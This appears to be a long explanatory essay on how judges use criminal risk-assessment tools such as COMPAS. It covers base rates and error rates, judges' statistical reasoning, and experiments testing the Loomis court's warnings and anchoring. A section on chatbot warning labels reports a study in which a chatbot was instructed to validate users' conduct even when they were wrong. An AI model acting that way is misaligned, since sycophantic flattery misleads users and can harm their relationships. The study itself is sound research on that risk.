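The gap comes from the difference in base rates. In both groups the tool makes one false flag for every two correct ones. The first group has twice as many reoffenders, so it gets twice as many correct flags and therefore twice as many false ones, 150 against 75. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, 500 against 750, so the share of them who are falsely flagged is three times as high, 30 percent against 10 percent.

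The general relation, with *p* for the base rate and *v* for the predictive value, is:

false positive rate = share of reoffenders flagged × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

If the predictive value and the share of reoffenders flagged are the same across groups, only the middle term can differ. It is 1 in the first group and one-third in the second. Groups with different base rates must then have different false positive rates, unless the tool makes no false flags.

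Adjusting the tool can shift the inequality from one measure to another but can't remove it. Flagging another 150 people in the second group who won't reoffend would raise that group's false positive rate to 30%, but only 40% of the people flagged in that group would reoffend. Alternatively, the tool could flag only 150 people in the first group, of whom 100 reoffend. That would keep the predictive value at 67% and cut the false positive rate to 10%, but the tool would miss 80% of the first group's reoffenders, compared with 40% of the second's.

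Angwin and colleagues also found that, after they accounted for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk prediction, and 77% more likely to get one for violent crime. Because this test holds later reoffending constant, it compares people with the same outcome, as the false positive rate does. The result therefore strengthens ProPublica's case on ProPublica's measure but does not affect Northpointe's claim about predictive value.

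The figure a judge needs depends on what she is deciding. If she knows nothing about a defendant except his label, she needs the predictive value. If she has already estimated his risk from the file, she needs to know how much more common a flag is among reoffenders than among non-reoffenders. It is twice as common in the first group of defendants and six times as common in the second. If she is deciding whether her court should use the tool at all, how its mistakes fall on innocent people matters a great deal, though she cannot calculate how much.

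These figures all depend on arrests, too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that criminal justice records reflect social and institutional biases. If police arrest members of the first group more readily for the same conduct, some of its 500 "reoffenders" have behaved no worse than people in the second group who weren't caught, and the predictive values are equal partly because of that difference in policing.

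Judges see defendants one at a time, and single cases are a poor way to evaluate a risk tool. *Machine Bias* opens with Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who picked up a child's bicycle and scored 8, and Vernon Prater, a white man with armed robbery convictions who scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison. Even the invented tool would produce 150 such pairs in the first group alone, because it flags 150 people who don't reoffend and misses 200 who do.

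### Tests of judges' statistical reasoning

A judge who reads that a tool has a false positive rate of 10% might conclude that 90% of the people it flags will reoffend. In the second group, the correct figure is 67%. The judge has confused the chance that a non-reoffender is flagged with the chance that a flagged person won't reoffend, a mistake psychologists call the inverse fallacy.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for this and four other errors. They adapted an old English case in which a barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passer-by. In their version, carelessly secured barrels break loose 90% of the time, properly secured barrels do so 1% of the time, and workers are careless with one barrel in 1,000. The judges had to say how likely it was that carelessness caused the accident.

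Out of 100,000 barrels, workers secure 100 carelessly, and 90 of those break loose. They secure the other 99,900 properly, and 999 of those break loose. So carelessness accounts for 90 of the 1,089 accidents, or about 8%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76 to 100%. The judges had only four ranges to choose from, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses. They still did somewhat better than lay people usually do on such problems.

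The same researchers later gave Florida trial judges three short puzzles, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the pair would cost $1.20. The ball costs five cents. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) reported that the 252 judges who answered all three puzzles got 1.23 right on average. Almost 31% got none right, and about 15% got all three. On the bat and ball puzzle, 175 judges said ten cents. On average, they estimated that 91% of their colleagues would solve it, while the judges who had solved it estimated 65%.

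The puzzles test whether someone checks a first answer, not whether she understands statistics. The judges also took them at a conference, with nothing at stake. The researchers accept that judges take more care in court, but doubt that this explains the result, because the judges worked in silence and were keen to hear their scores afterwards. The overconfidence is more worrying than the average score, because a judge who finds a risk score easy to interpret has no reason to look for help.

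None of this suggests that judges reason worse than other educated people. Harvard students averaged 1.43 on the same puzzles and University of Michigan students 1.18. Most educated people can't interpret a risk score properly without preparation, and a law degree doesn't provide that preparation. People do much better on such problems when the numbers are given as counts, as in the barrel calculation above.

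*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) came closer to testing what judges know about science. It surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 decision in which the US Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence. *Daubert* tells judges to consider, among other things, a method's error rate and its falsifiability, meaning whether a test could prove it wrong. The judges overwhelmingly supported this screening role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates.

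The 4% figure probably underestimates how many judges could follow a good explanation of error rates, because the survey is 25 years old and explaining a concept to an interviewer is harder than recognising it in a report. But the warning doesn't explain error rates, so a judge who reads that COMPAS may "disproportionately classify minority offenders" has to work out which error rate the critics mean.

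*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run in 2022 with 1,019 people who had worked in law enforcement or law, including judges. The respondents voiced doubts about algorithms, yet when they forecast reoffending they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to advice from their peers or an experienced judge. Their doubts didn't stop them from using the algorithm's advice, and may have been too general to help them decide when to set it aside. The experiments didn't test whether anyone could tell a good tool from a bad one.

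### Virginia judges and a tool with a published method

It is hard to tell whether judges misunderstand COMPAS or simply can't see inside it. Virginia's sentencing tool, the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, is a better test of understanding because the state publishes it. The tool identifies low-risk drug and property offenders whom a judge might sentence to something other than prison. For larceny, it uses only five facts: the offender's age, gender, adult felony convictions and adult prison or jail terms, and whether the offender was on probation or under some similar restraint at the time.

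Monahan, Metz and Garrett surveyed the state's circuit judges about the tool in *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (2018). *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020), a later article on the same research, reports that 85 of the 161 judges replied. Eight in ten said they were "familiar" or "very familiar" with the tool. About half said they always or almost always considered its results, and another third said they usually did. About half said they gave equal weight to the tool and their own experience, while a third said they relied mainly on experience.

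Those answers count against the idea that risk tools simply confuse judges, but the judges were describing themselves, and the published results don't show what "familiar" covered. A judge could know the worksheet well without knowing how often low-risk offenders reoffend. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), another article on the Virginia research, 12% of the drug offenders whom the tool rated low risk were convicted of a new felony within three years of release, compared with 44% of those it rated higher risk. For property offenders, the figures were 19% and 38%. The rating therefore deserves more weight in a drug case than in a larceny case, but nobody asked the judges whether they knew these figures.

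Interviews with 24 of the judges revealed bigger gaps in knowledge. Metz, Monahan and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and Resources*, found that some judges knew and valued the tool while others "lack knowledge altogether of its function and empirical basis". Virginia had used the tool statewide since 2002, so secrecy and novelty can't explain this. Garrett and Monahan were not surprised, given that judges received almost no training on risk assessment. Judges who ignore the tool may also have been less likely to return a survey about it, in which case the real gaps are wider. One judge who did reply compared using the tool to visiting psychics and paid "very little attention" to the worksheets.

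That judge may have trusted his or her own judgment more. Garrett and Monahan describe a separate survey of 137 judges in 37 states, many of whom believed they predicted reoffending better than the tools did. The sample was small and unrepresentative. The belief isn't absurd, because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results in studies that compare judges with algorithms. But a judge can't check it from her own cases. She may never hear what happened to most of the people she sentenced, and she can't learn what those she imprisoned would have done if released.

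### Expert evidence in other fields

Judges decide cases about surgical errors and bridge collapses without being surgeons or engineers. Abrahamson quoted Judge Richard Posner's remark that "most judges are generalists" who increasingly face complexities they find hard to understand. If generalists can hear a malpractice case, it isn't obvious why they need special expertise to read a risk score.

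In a malpractice case, though, each side can hire a surgeon, and each lawyer can question the other side's surgeon with advice from her own. The judge doesn't have to find the weak point in a study herself, because someone with a strong motive has already looked for it. She has to follow an argument between two experts, which is much easier.

Admissibility rules also give a judge a way to refuse bad evidence. Under *Daubert*, as *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarises it, she considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether it is valid and accurate. Judges seem to have become stricter as a result. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Miletich and colleagues, 2002) describes surveys of federal judges about civil trials before and after the decision. The journalist Janet Raloff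 reports that 75% of the judges in 1991 had admitted all the expert evidence in their most recent trial, compared with 59% in 1998.

Stricter judges don't necessarily exclude the right experts. *Black Robes and White Coats*, a review of medical testimony, acknowledges that judges may now scrutinise experts more closely and consistently, but questions whether they always know enough to screen them adequately. *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, cites de Roo and colleagues' finding that judges and lawyers struggle to spot flawed forensic reports and look less hard at reports from well-known institutions. Judges might also look less hard at COMPAS scores, which reach them in a report from the state's own corrections department. The comparison with other fields is therefore less reassuring than it first looks, even where judges have every procedural advantage.

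Judges have few ways to evaluate a risk tool at sentencing. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, but Justice Bradley declined to consider the point because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. The score arrives as an attachment, so there is nobody to cross-examine about it unless somebody calls a witness. A concurring judge in an Iowa case, *State v. Guise*, criticized courts for presenting "mere conclusions" from risk tools "without statistical context", but a judge who lacks that context often has nobody at the hearing to ask.

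Defendants can call an expert if they can afford one, and Loomis called David Thompson. But because the COMPAS method was secret, much of Thompson's evidence was a list of things the court did not know. Judge Horne had already sentenced Loomis when Thompson told him that showing a court the COMPAS graphs amounted to "mis-informing" it.

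## Experiments that tested the warning

A judge who cannot evaluate the research on COMPAS has little guidance beyond the warning. Two research teams have tested how members of the public respond to it. One team asked participants to predict reoffending and the other asked them to make bail decisions, so neither tested sentencing.

### One caution and forty defendants

The computer scientists Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo published the earlier test in 2019. They recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into three groups of 75. Everyone read the same 40 short profiles, drawn from ProPublica's data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Each profile gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record.

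One group of participants saw only the defendants' profiles. A second group also saw each defendant's COMPAS score. A third saw the profile, the score and one sentence from the *Loomis* warning, which cautions that COMPAS may disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk. Participants gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. They earned a dollar, plus two more if they got over 65% of the answers right.

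People without scores were right 54.2% of the time, people with scores alone 51.0%, and people with scores and the caution 53.5%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The caution's 2.5-point advantage over the score alone had a p-value of 0.149, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about one point worse to about six points better. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, so a six-point gain would have closed more than two-fifths of the gap between COMPAS and the people who saw only its score.

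All three groups predicted poorly. About 55% of the people in ProPublica's full dataset did not reoffend, so answering "no" every time would have been about as accurate as reading the profiles. Copying the COMPAS prediction would have been much more accurate. On average, then, these participants used the score too little, and a warning that made them trust it even less would probably not have improved their accuracy.

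### What unchanged accuracy can hide

Vaccaro and Waldo suggested that people often skim disclaimers like this one. That may be true, but the accuracy figures don't show it, because a disclaimer can change a reader's answers without changing her accuracy. Suppose she would have agreed with the score on 100 defendants, but the disclaimer leads her to change her answer on ten of them. If the score was right about five of the ten and wrong about the other five, her accuracy stays the same.

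The caution about minority offenders could easily change which errors readers make without changing their overall accuracy. A reader who took it seriously would predict reoffending for fewer black defendants. She would wrongly flag fewer people who would not reoffend, but miss more of those who would. Because these changes can cancel out, overall accuracy doesn't show whether the false positive rate for black defendants fell, which a court worried about racial disparity would want to know.

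A yes-or-no prediction also doesn't show smaller changes in a reader's estimate. If the caution lowers her estimate from 46% to 37.5%, she has made the kind of adjustment the court hoped for, but she answers "no" both times.

The participants' comments are better evidence about whether they noticed the caution. When Vaccaro and Waldo asked how they had used the COMPAS scores, some said they ignored them, some relied on them heavily, and others used them as a starting point or a check on their own view. They didn't mention the caution. This suggests that they paid little attention to it, though the question was about the scores, and someone can adjust for a caution without reporting it. They were also working fast. In a pilot, the survey took about 15 minutes, or roughly 22 seconds per defendant.

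### Scores as anchors

The Harvard comment on *Loomis* had predicted that judges would anchor on the scores. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen, even an uninformative one. In the classic demonstration, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African nations were in the United Nations. Those who spun 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who spun 65 guessed 45%. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and don't adjust far enough.

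Vaccaro and Waldo looked for the same effect in a second experiment with the same 40 defendants. They lowered every COMPAS score by three points for one group of participants and raised it by three points for the other, within the limits of a scale from 0 to 10. Participants who saw the lowered scores gave an average rating of 3.88, about 35% below the 5.96 average among those who saw the raised scores. (The published figure of 42.3% divides the gap by the midpoint of the two averages.) The researchers also calculated an anchoring index, the difference between participants' answers as a share of the difference between the scores they saw. The index would be 0% if participants ignored the score and 100% if they copied it. The average was about 57%.

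This result is worrying for cases where the tool is wrong, because people moved more than halfway towards a false score. It is weaker evidence of bias than the wheel experiment, because a COMPAS score has some connection to reoffending, while a spin of the wheel has none to the United Nations. The participants also had no reason to suspect that anyone had altered the score, and it is sensible to move towards a score that probably draws on better information than you have. Over-reliance would mean moving further than the tool's accuracy justified. This result does not show that, and the first experiment suggests that people may not have moved far enough.

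The second experiment also had no group that saw the caution, so it can't show whether a warning reduces a score's influence. A researcher could test this by raising and lowering the scores, with and without the full warning, and comparing how far apart readers' ratings were for the high and low scores. If the gap were two points without the warning and one point with it, the warning would have halved the score's influence, whether or not accuracy changed.

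Other experiments with lay people have found less influence. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) reported that participants did not anchor on a risk tool's predictions. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked participants to predict whether defendants from a set of fifty in Broward County would reoffend. They then showed participants a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right 68% of the time, and asked again. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

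That figure understates the influence of the advice, because people had a reason to change their answers only when the program's prediction differed from theirs. If the two differed in 35% of cases, for example, a 7% rate of change would mean that people switched in one out of five of those cases. The order of events probably matters too, since people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it. Vaccaro and Waldo's participants saw the score before answering. A Wisconsin judge's situation is closer to theirs, because the score comes attached to the presentence report.

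Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also tried to make people use the advice better. Telling them after every case whether the defendant had reoffended didn't make them more likely to follow it, and neither did paying them for correct predictions. Paying them to agree with the program did work, so they could follow the advice when they had a reason to. A warning against over-reliance can't correct much when the advice has so little influence to begin with.

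### The court's warnings in fifty bail cases

Engel and Grgić-Hlača, two of the same researchers, then ran the most direct test of the Wisconsin court's solution in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (2021). They used the series of warnings that the court requires, rather than a single caution as Vaccaro and Waldo had. The participants were 878 Americans who had served on juries or had similar jury experience. They judged fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated how likely the defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail.

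The warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence in those estimates, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. The change in the estimates is good evidence that participants noticed the warnings, which counts against the theory that disclaimers fail simply because readers skip them, at least when participants in an experiment are shown the court's full text.

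The warnings may have left decisions unchanged because the court's language is hard to follow, so the researchers rewrote them in plain language. The results were essentially the same. Either participants had understood the original well enough, or even the clearer version contained nothing they could use.

The researchers also told some participants that the machine's predictions weren't very accurate, but this made no real difference either. Of all these experiments, this test comes closest to addressing the Harvard comment's complaint that the warning doesn't include how strong the criticisms are. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix the warning by adding numbers, although a general accuracy figure isn't the number a judge needs.

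Two equally accurate tools can deserve very different weight. Suppose each scores 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. One tool flags 450 people, of whom 270 reoffend, and the other flags 150, of whom 120 reoffend. Both tools are right about 690 people, or 69%. But the first tool's flag is 2.25 times as common among reoffenders as among non-reoffenders, and the second tool's flag is six times as common. If a judge has put a defendant's risk at 30%, a flag from the first tool should raise her estimate to about 49%, and a flag from the second should raise it to about 72%. A judge who knows only that the tool is right 69% of the time can't tell which adjustment to make. The experiment therefore shows that disclosing low accuracy wasn't enough, but not whether figures for each score level would work better.

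In another variation, Engel and Grgić-Hlača had some participants decide on bail only after seeing the machine's prediction. People who decide beforehand may stick to their decision out of consistency, and then no warning about the prediction could have much effect. The warnings still didn't affect bail decisions when participants saw the prediction first. This makes the main finding more relevant to courts, where judges aren't asked for a provisional decision before they open the report.

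The researchers then included a larger share of defendants who had committed violent crimes, in case people took the warnings more seriously when a mistake could get somebody hurt. They tried this with predictions of any crime and with predictions of violent crime only. Neither version changed the results.

Only a much stronger treatment affected whether people followed the advice. When participants received feedback and payment for correct answers, the warnings had a small, weakly significant effect. Adding striking graphical warnings made the effect significant by the usual standard. People then followed the advice less, but the drop was largest where the advice was closer to the truth.

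This is worse than a general loss of trust, which would have led people to reject good and bad advice at similar rates. One possible explanation is that people doubt advice most when it contradicts a strong first impression, and those may be the cases where a statistical tool has most to add. The safeguard requires readers to notice the warning and to give the score about the right weight, and the strongest version of the warning achieved only the first.

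A court would also struggle to reproduce that version. It could put a large red graphic on a presentence report, but it could not tell a judge after each case whether she had been right or pay her a bonus for correct predictions.

### When estimates change and decisions do not

In a single case, a warning can change a judge's estimate of risk without changing her decision. If her estimate was already below the threshold at which she would detain the defendant, lowering it further leaves the decision the same, even though the warning may have worked properly.

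This explanation is less convincing across fifty cases, because some defendants should fall close to the line between release and detention, and some decisions about them should change if the estimates move. Those changes might go in both directions and cancel out in the average. The estimates might also have moved too little to affect decisions, or people might have decided on bail partly for reasons other than risk, such as the seriousness of the charge.

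A tool can also affect how people turn an estimate of risk into a decision. For *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked 2,140 lay participants to make simulated government decisions, including some about pretrial release. In the pretrial task, seeing a risk assessment made people more sensitive to increases in the risk they perceived. A score can therefore lead someone to detain a defendant by making risk feel more important, even if it barely changes their estimate of how risky the defendant is. A warning about the tool's accuracy doesn't address this, because the problem is how much risk should matter compared with the defendant's liberty.

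The difference between estimates and decisions also makes it harder for a court to review the case. A defendant on appeal can see whether the judge released him and read any reasons she gave, but he can't see whether the warning moved her private estimate by a few points. Neither team tested whether an outsider could tell from a participant's explanation that the warning had influenced her. The closest evidence is the comments that Vaccaro and Waldo collected, which show no sign of the warning.

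### Warnings on chatbots

An experiment on chatbots found a similar split between what people think of advice and what they do with it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. One banner disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI. Another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

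Disclosing that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two more explicit banners slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their ratings of its objectivity, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither banner reliably made people less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise and repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may therefore offer "a false sense of protection".

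The evidence that the chatbot's influence persisted despite the warning is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The two explicit banners reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but both were only slightly smaller than some of the changes in trust and objectivity that were significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. They measured each banner's effect on both this belief and willingness to make repairs, and only one of these four comparisons was precise enough to rule out an effect of that size. The experiment shows that the banners didn't produce a large change in behaviour, but they may have produced a modest one.

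The finding only partly applies to risk scores. The chatbot flattered people about their own conduct, and most people would like to believe flattery. A COMPAS score describes a stranger, so a judge has no such personal reason to believe it. Unlike most of the *Loomis* cautions, the chatbot banner told readers which way the advice was likely to be wrong. It still had little effect on behaviour, which is a bad sign for vaguer warnings.

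If researchers surveyed Wisconsin judges and found that the warning had made them more sceptical of COMPAS, they would still know very little about its effect on the sentences those judges impose. The legal and law enforcement professionals whom Kennedy and colleagues tested showed a similar gap between their opinions of algorithms and their use of them.

### Whether judges would respond differently

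Judges have legal training, a full case file and a duty to follow the state supreme court, so experiments on the public may not reveal much about them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defend using lay people by arguing that judges differ in their experience, their exposure to risk tools and the attitudes of their local courts, which could distort the results. This argument isn't very strong, because those differences would tend to balance out if researchers randomly gave the warning to half of a large group of judges. A better argument is that researchers can recruit hundreds of lay people far more easily than hundreds of judges. Fogliato and colleagues accept that lay participants make predictions while experts make real decisions, but they think such studies can still reveal general patterns in how people work with algorithms.

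Anchoring appears to be one of those patterns. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents visit a house and value it after reading a booklet that contained either a high or a low asking price. The price influenced the agents nearly as much as it influenced business students with no experience of selling property. The anchoring index was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students, so expertise seems to have helped a little.

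In the best-known study of anchoring in criminal sentencing, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifter's case file and had them roll a pair of loaded dice before choosing a prison sentence. The average sentence was about five months after a low roll and about eight after a high one. Everyone could see that the number came from dice, so they would have learned nothing new from a warning that it was unreliable. Evidently, a number can influence the sentences that legally trained people choose even when they know it is worthless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite research on court records that is consistent with anchoring outside the laboratory.

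The dice experiment is the strongest evidence against the court's assumption that a judge who understands a score's weaknesses can give it the right weight, but it differs from real sentencing. The legal professionals were sentencing an imaginary shoplifter and had no strong reason to prefer five months to eight. In a real case, a judge would have her own past sentences and the lawyers' recommendations, often including a prosecutor's proposed term, and any of these might compete with a risk score as an anchor. A COMPAS score is also a rank from one to ten, not a number of months, so it cannot suggest a sentence length as directly as a dice roll can.

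Other experiments have tested whether judges can follow an instruction to disregard information, which is closer to a warning. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005) reports experiments by Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski, who had tested judges with the barrel problem. The researchers gave judges hypothetical cases, some of which contained facts that the law required them to ignore. The judges had trouble disregarding settlement demands, a conversation between a client and his lawyer, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal convictions, and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. Such facts influenced even judges who had themselves ruled them inadmissible.

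But the judges succeeded in two of the tasks. They were able to ignore a confession that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. They could also ignore what the police had found in a search when deciding whether there had been good enough grounds for it. This may be because judges regularly deal with both problems and have detailed legal rules for them, so they can follow familiar steps instead of trying to forget what they know.

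Those results bear most directly on the court's rule that a risk score must not determine how severe a sentence is. A judge who has seen "high risk" and must choose between four years and six faces much the same task as the judges who had to ignore information the government had promised not to use. Under the cautions about accuracy, she may use the score but should discount it. This may be easier because she doesn't have to pretend she never saw the score, or harder because she has no rule for judging when she has discounted it enough. The two successes suggest that a judge would do better with a fixed procedure, such as choosing the sentence length before seeing the score, than with a general reminder to be careful.

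Judges may also base their decisions on fewer facts than they realise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a two-factor rule best accounted for the decisions of about three-quarters of the judges. If the risk score isn't one of a judge's two factors, a warning about it can change her estimate of risk without changing her decision, as happened with the lay participants. If the score is one of them, a warning that slightly lowers her confidence in it may not make her consider a third factor.

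Some of the court's cautions were also barely relevant to the bail setting. For example, the caution that COMPAS was not built for sentencing gives someone deciding on bail hardly any reason to change her mind. The experiments may therefore underestimate the warning's effect at sentencing. They may also overestimate it, because participants saw the warning during a single session. A Wisconsin judge sees the same paragraph in report after report for years, and people tend to stop reading text that never changes.

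## Whether judges over-rely on risk scores in real courts

The case against warnings assumes that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. If a judge already gives the score about the right weight, skimming the warning does little harm. The Harvard comment based this assumption mainly on laboratory research on anchoring, and Freeman based it on automation bias. Researchers have since studied judges using scores in many thousands of real cases, and the results only partly support the critics.

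### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias, or undue trust in automated advice, can cause. In a commission error, someone acts on bad advice. For example, a judge might jail a defendant because of a high score, even though the file shows that the score counts another man's arrests. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a judge overlooks a threat to a witness because the score is low. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people who have seen a tool make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

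In court, judges could plausibly rely too much on risk scores (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Time pressure and complex tasks increase automation bias, and bail hearings can last less than five minutes. But people rely less blindly on automation when they have to answer to others for their decisions, as judges do. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as spotting a fault from a cockpit, where the fact to be discovered already exists. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in tasks that, like predicting reoffending, involve forecasting what people will do, where every method makes mistakes.

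A researcher can't detect either tendency just from how often judges follow a tool's recommendations. The researcher needs to know what the judges would have decided without the tool and whether the tool made their decisions better or worse. Suppose a judge agrees with a tool in 90 cases out of 100. If she would have made the same 90 decisions without it, the tool didn't influence her. If she would have agreed in only 60, the tool changed 30 decisions, but she over-relied on it only if those changes made her decisions worse.

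### The Dane County bail trial

Kosuke Imai and colleagues designed a trial that could answer both questions, and first reported it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). It took place at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to 2019. The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases a defendant without payment, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to be released. Whether the case number was odd or even determined if the judge received a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail risk tool with published factors and weights.

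The PSA uses the defendant's age and nine facts about his criminal history. A judge can check its arithmetic: for the risk of missing court, a pending charge adds one point, a prior conviction adds one, and two or more missed court dates in the past two years add four. Someone with all three has six points, which convert to a score of 5 on a scale of 1 to 6. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

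Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. A computer calculated the PSA in every case, so they could compare the PSA's recommendation with the judge's decision even when the judge hadn't seen that recommendation.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
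| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Total agreement | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations about 70% of the time in cases where the judge did not see them. That figure overstates how closely the judge's views matched the PSA, because many matches would occur by chance. The judge chose signature bonds in 75% of these cases and the PSA recommended them in 64%, so if the decisions and recommendations had been unrelated, they would still have matched 57% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but in the trial's table this is the rate for cases in which the judge did not see them.

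Showing the judge the PSA's recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Without the recommendation, the judge would have disagreed with the PSA in about 30 cases out of 100, and seeing it removed about six of those disagreements.

The recommendations moved the judge's decisions in both directions. When the PSA favoured cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. When the PSA favoured a signature bond, seeing the recommendation reduced the use of cash bail from 15% to 11%. Overall use of cash bail hardly changed, from 25% to 26%, so comparing only the totals would have shown no effect.

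It is harder to tell whether these changes were improvements. If a defendant gets cash bail, nobody can observe how he would have behaved on a signature bond, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues solved part of this problem through randomisation, which should give the two groups about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of those people gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is unnecessary. So if seeing the PSA raises the share of correct signature bonds by one percentage point, it must lower the share of unnecessary cash bail by one point.

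Imai (2024) published the counts in slides for a talk with the same title. Without the PSA, 22.4% of all defendants got a signature bond and then committed a new crime, compared with 21.3% when the judge saw the PSA. The share who got a signature bond and committed no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. The two kinds of error combined fell by about 1.7 points, with a margin of error, given the group sizes, of about seven points either way before any statistical adjustment. The researchers found no significant change in errors about new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates, but a trial of this size could have missed a change of several points.

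The results would probably have been worse if the judge had followed every recommendation. The PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, while the judge imposed it in about a quarter, so the tool alone would have required cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. It also made significantly more errors than the judge about violent crime. That is a harsh test because only 6% of the defendants committed a new violent crime, so any rule that requires cash from a third of defendants will usually be wrong when it does. The judge rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the PSA improved the choice of which to reject.

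All this evidence comes from one judge setting bail with a published tool. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the trial's design may also have weakened the tool's influence. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore a score she sees in only half of the cases. She might also learn the tool's logic and apply it in cases without a score, which would make her decisions in the two groups more similar. Either way, the trial would underestimate the effect of using the PSA in every case.

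Raji and Liu's mathematical models also allow for a judge to respond less to the tool when she sees more high-risk labels than she can act on, or learns about more of the tool's mistakes. They prove that such reactions would distort an experiment's results, but they don't have evidence of how the Dane County judge reacted.

### Sentencing in Virginia

The most detailed evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet, and if the defendant scores below a cut-off, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Those just below it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were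 about 23% shorter. Because defendants with nearly equal scores pose similar risks, the recommendation must account for most of the difference.

Judges followed the recommendation in 44% of the cases that had one. On its own, this figure doesn't show that they relied on the tool too little, just as the Dane County judge's 70% agreement doesn't show over-reliance. Some defendants in the 44% would have received an alternative punishment even without the recommendation. Prosecutors also influenced many of these decisions, because nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas and the scores were available during plea negotiations.

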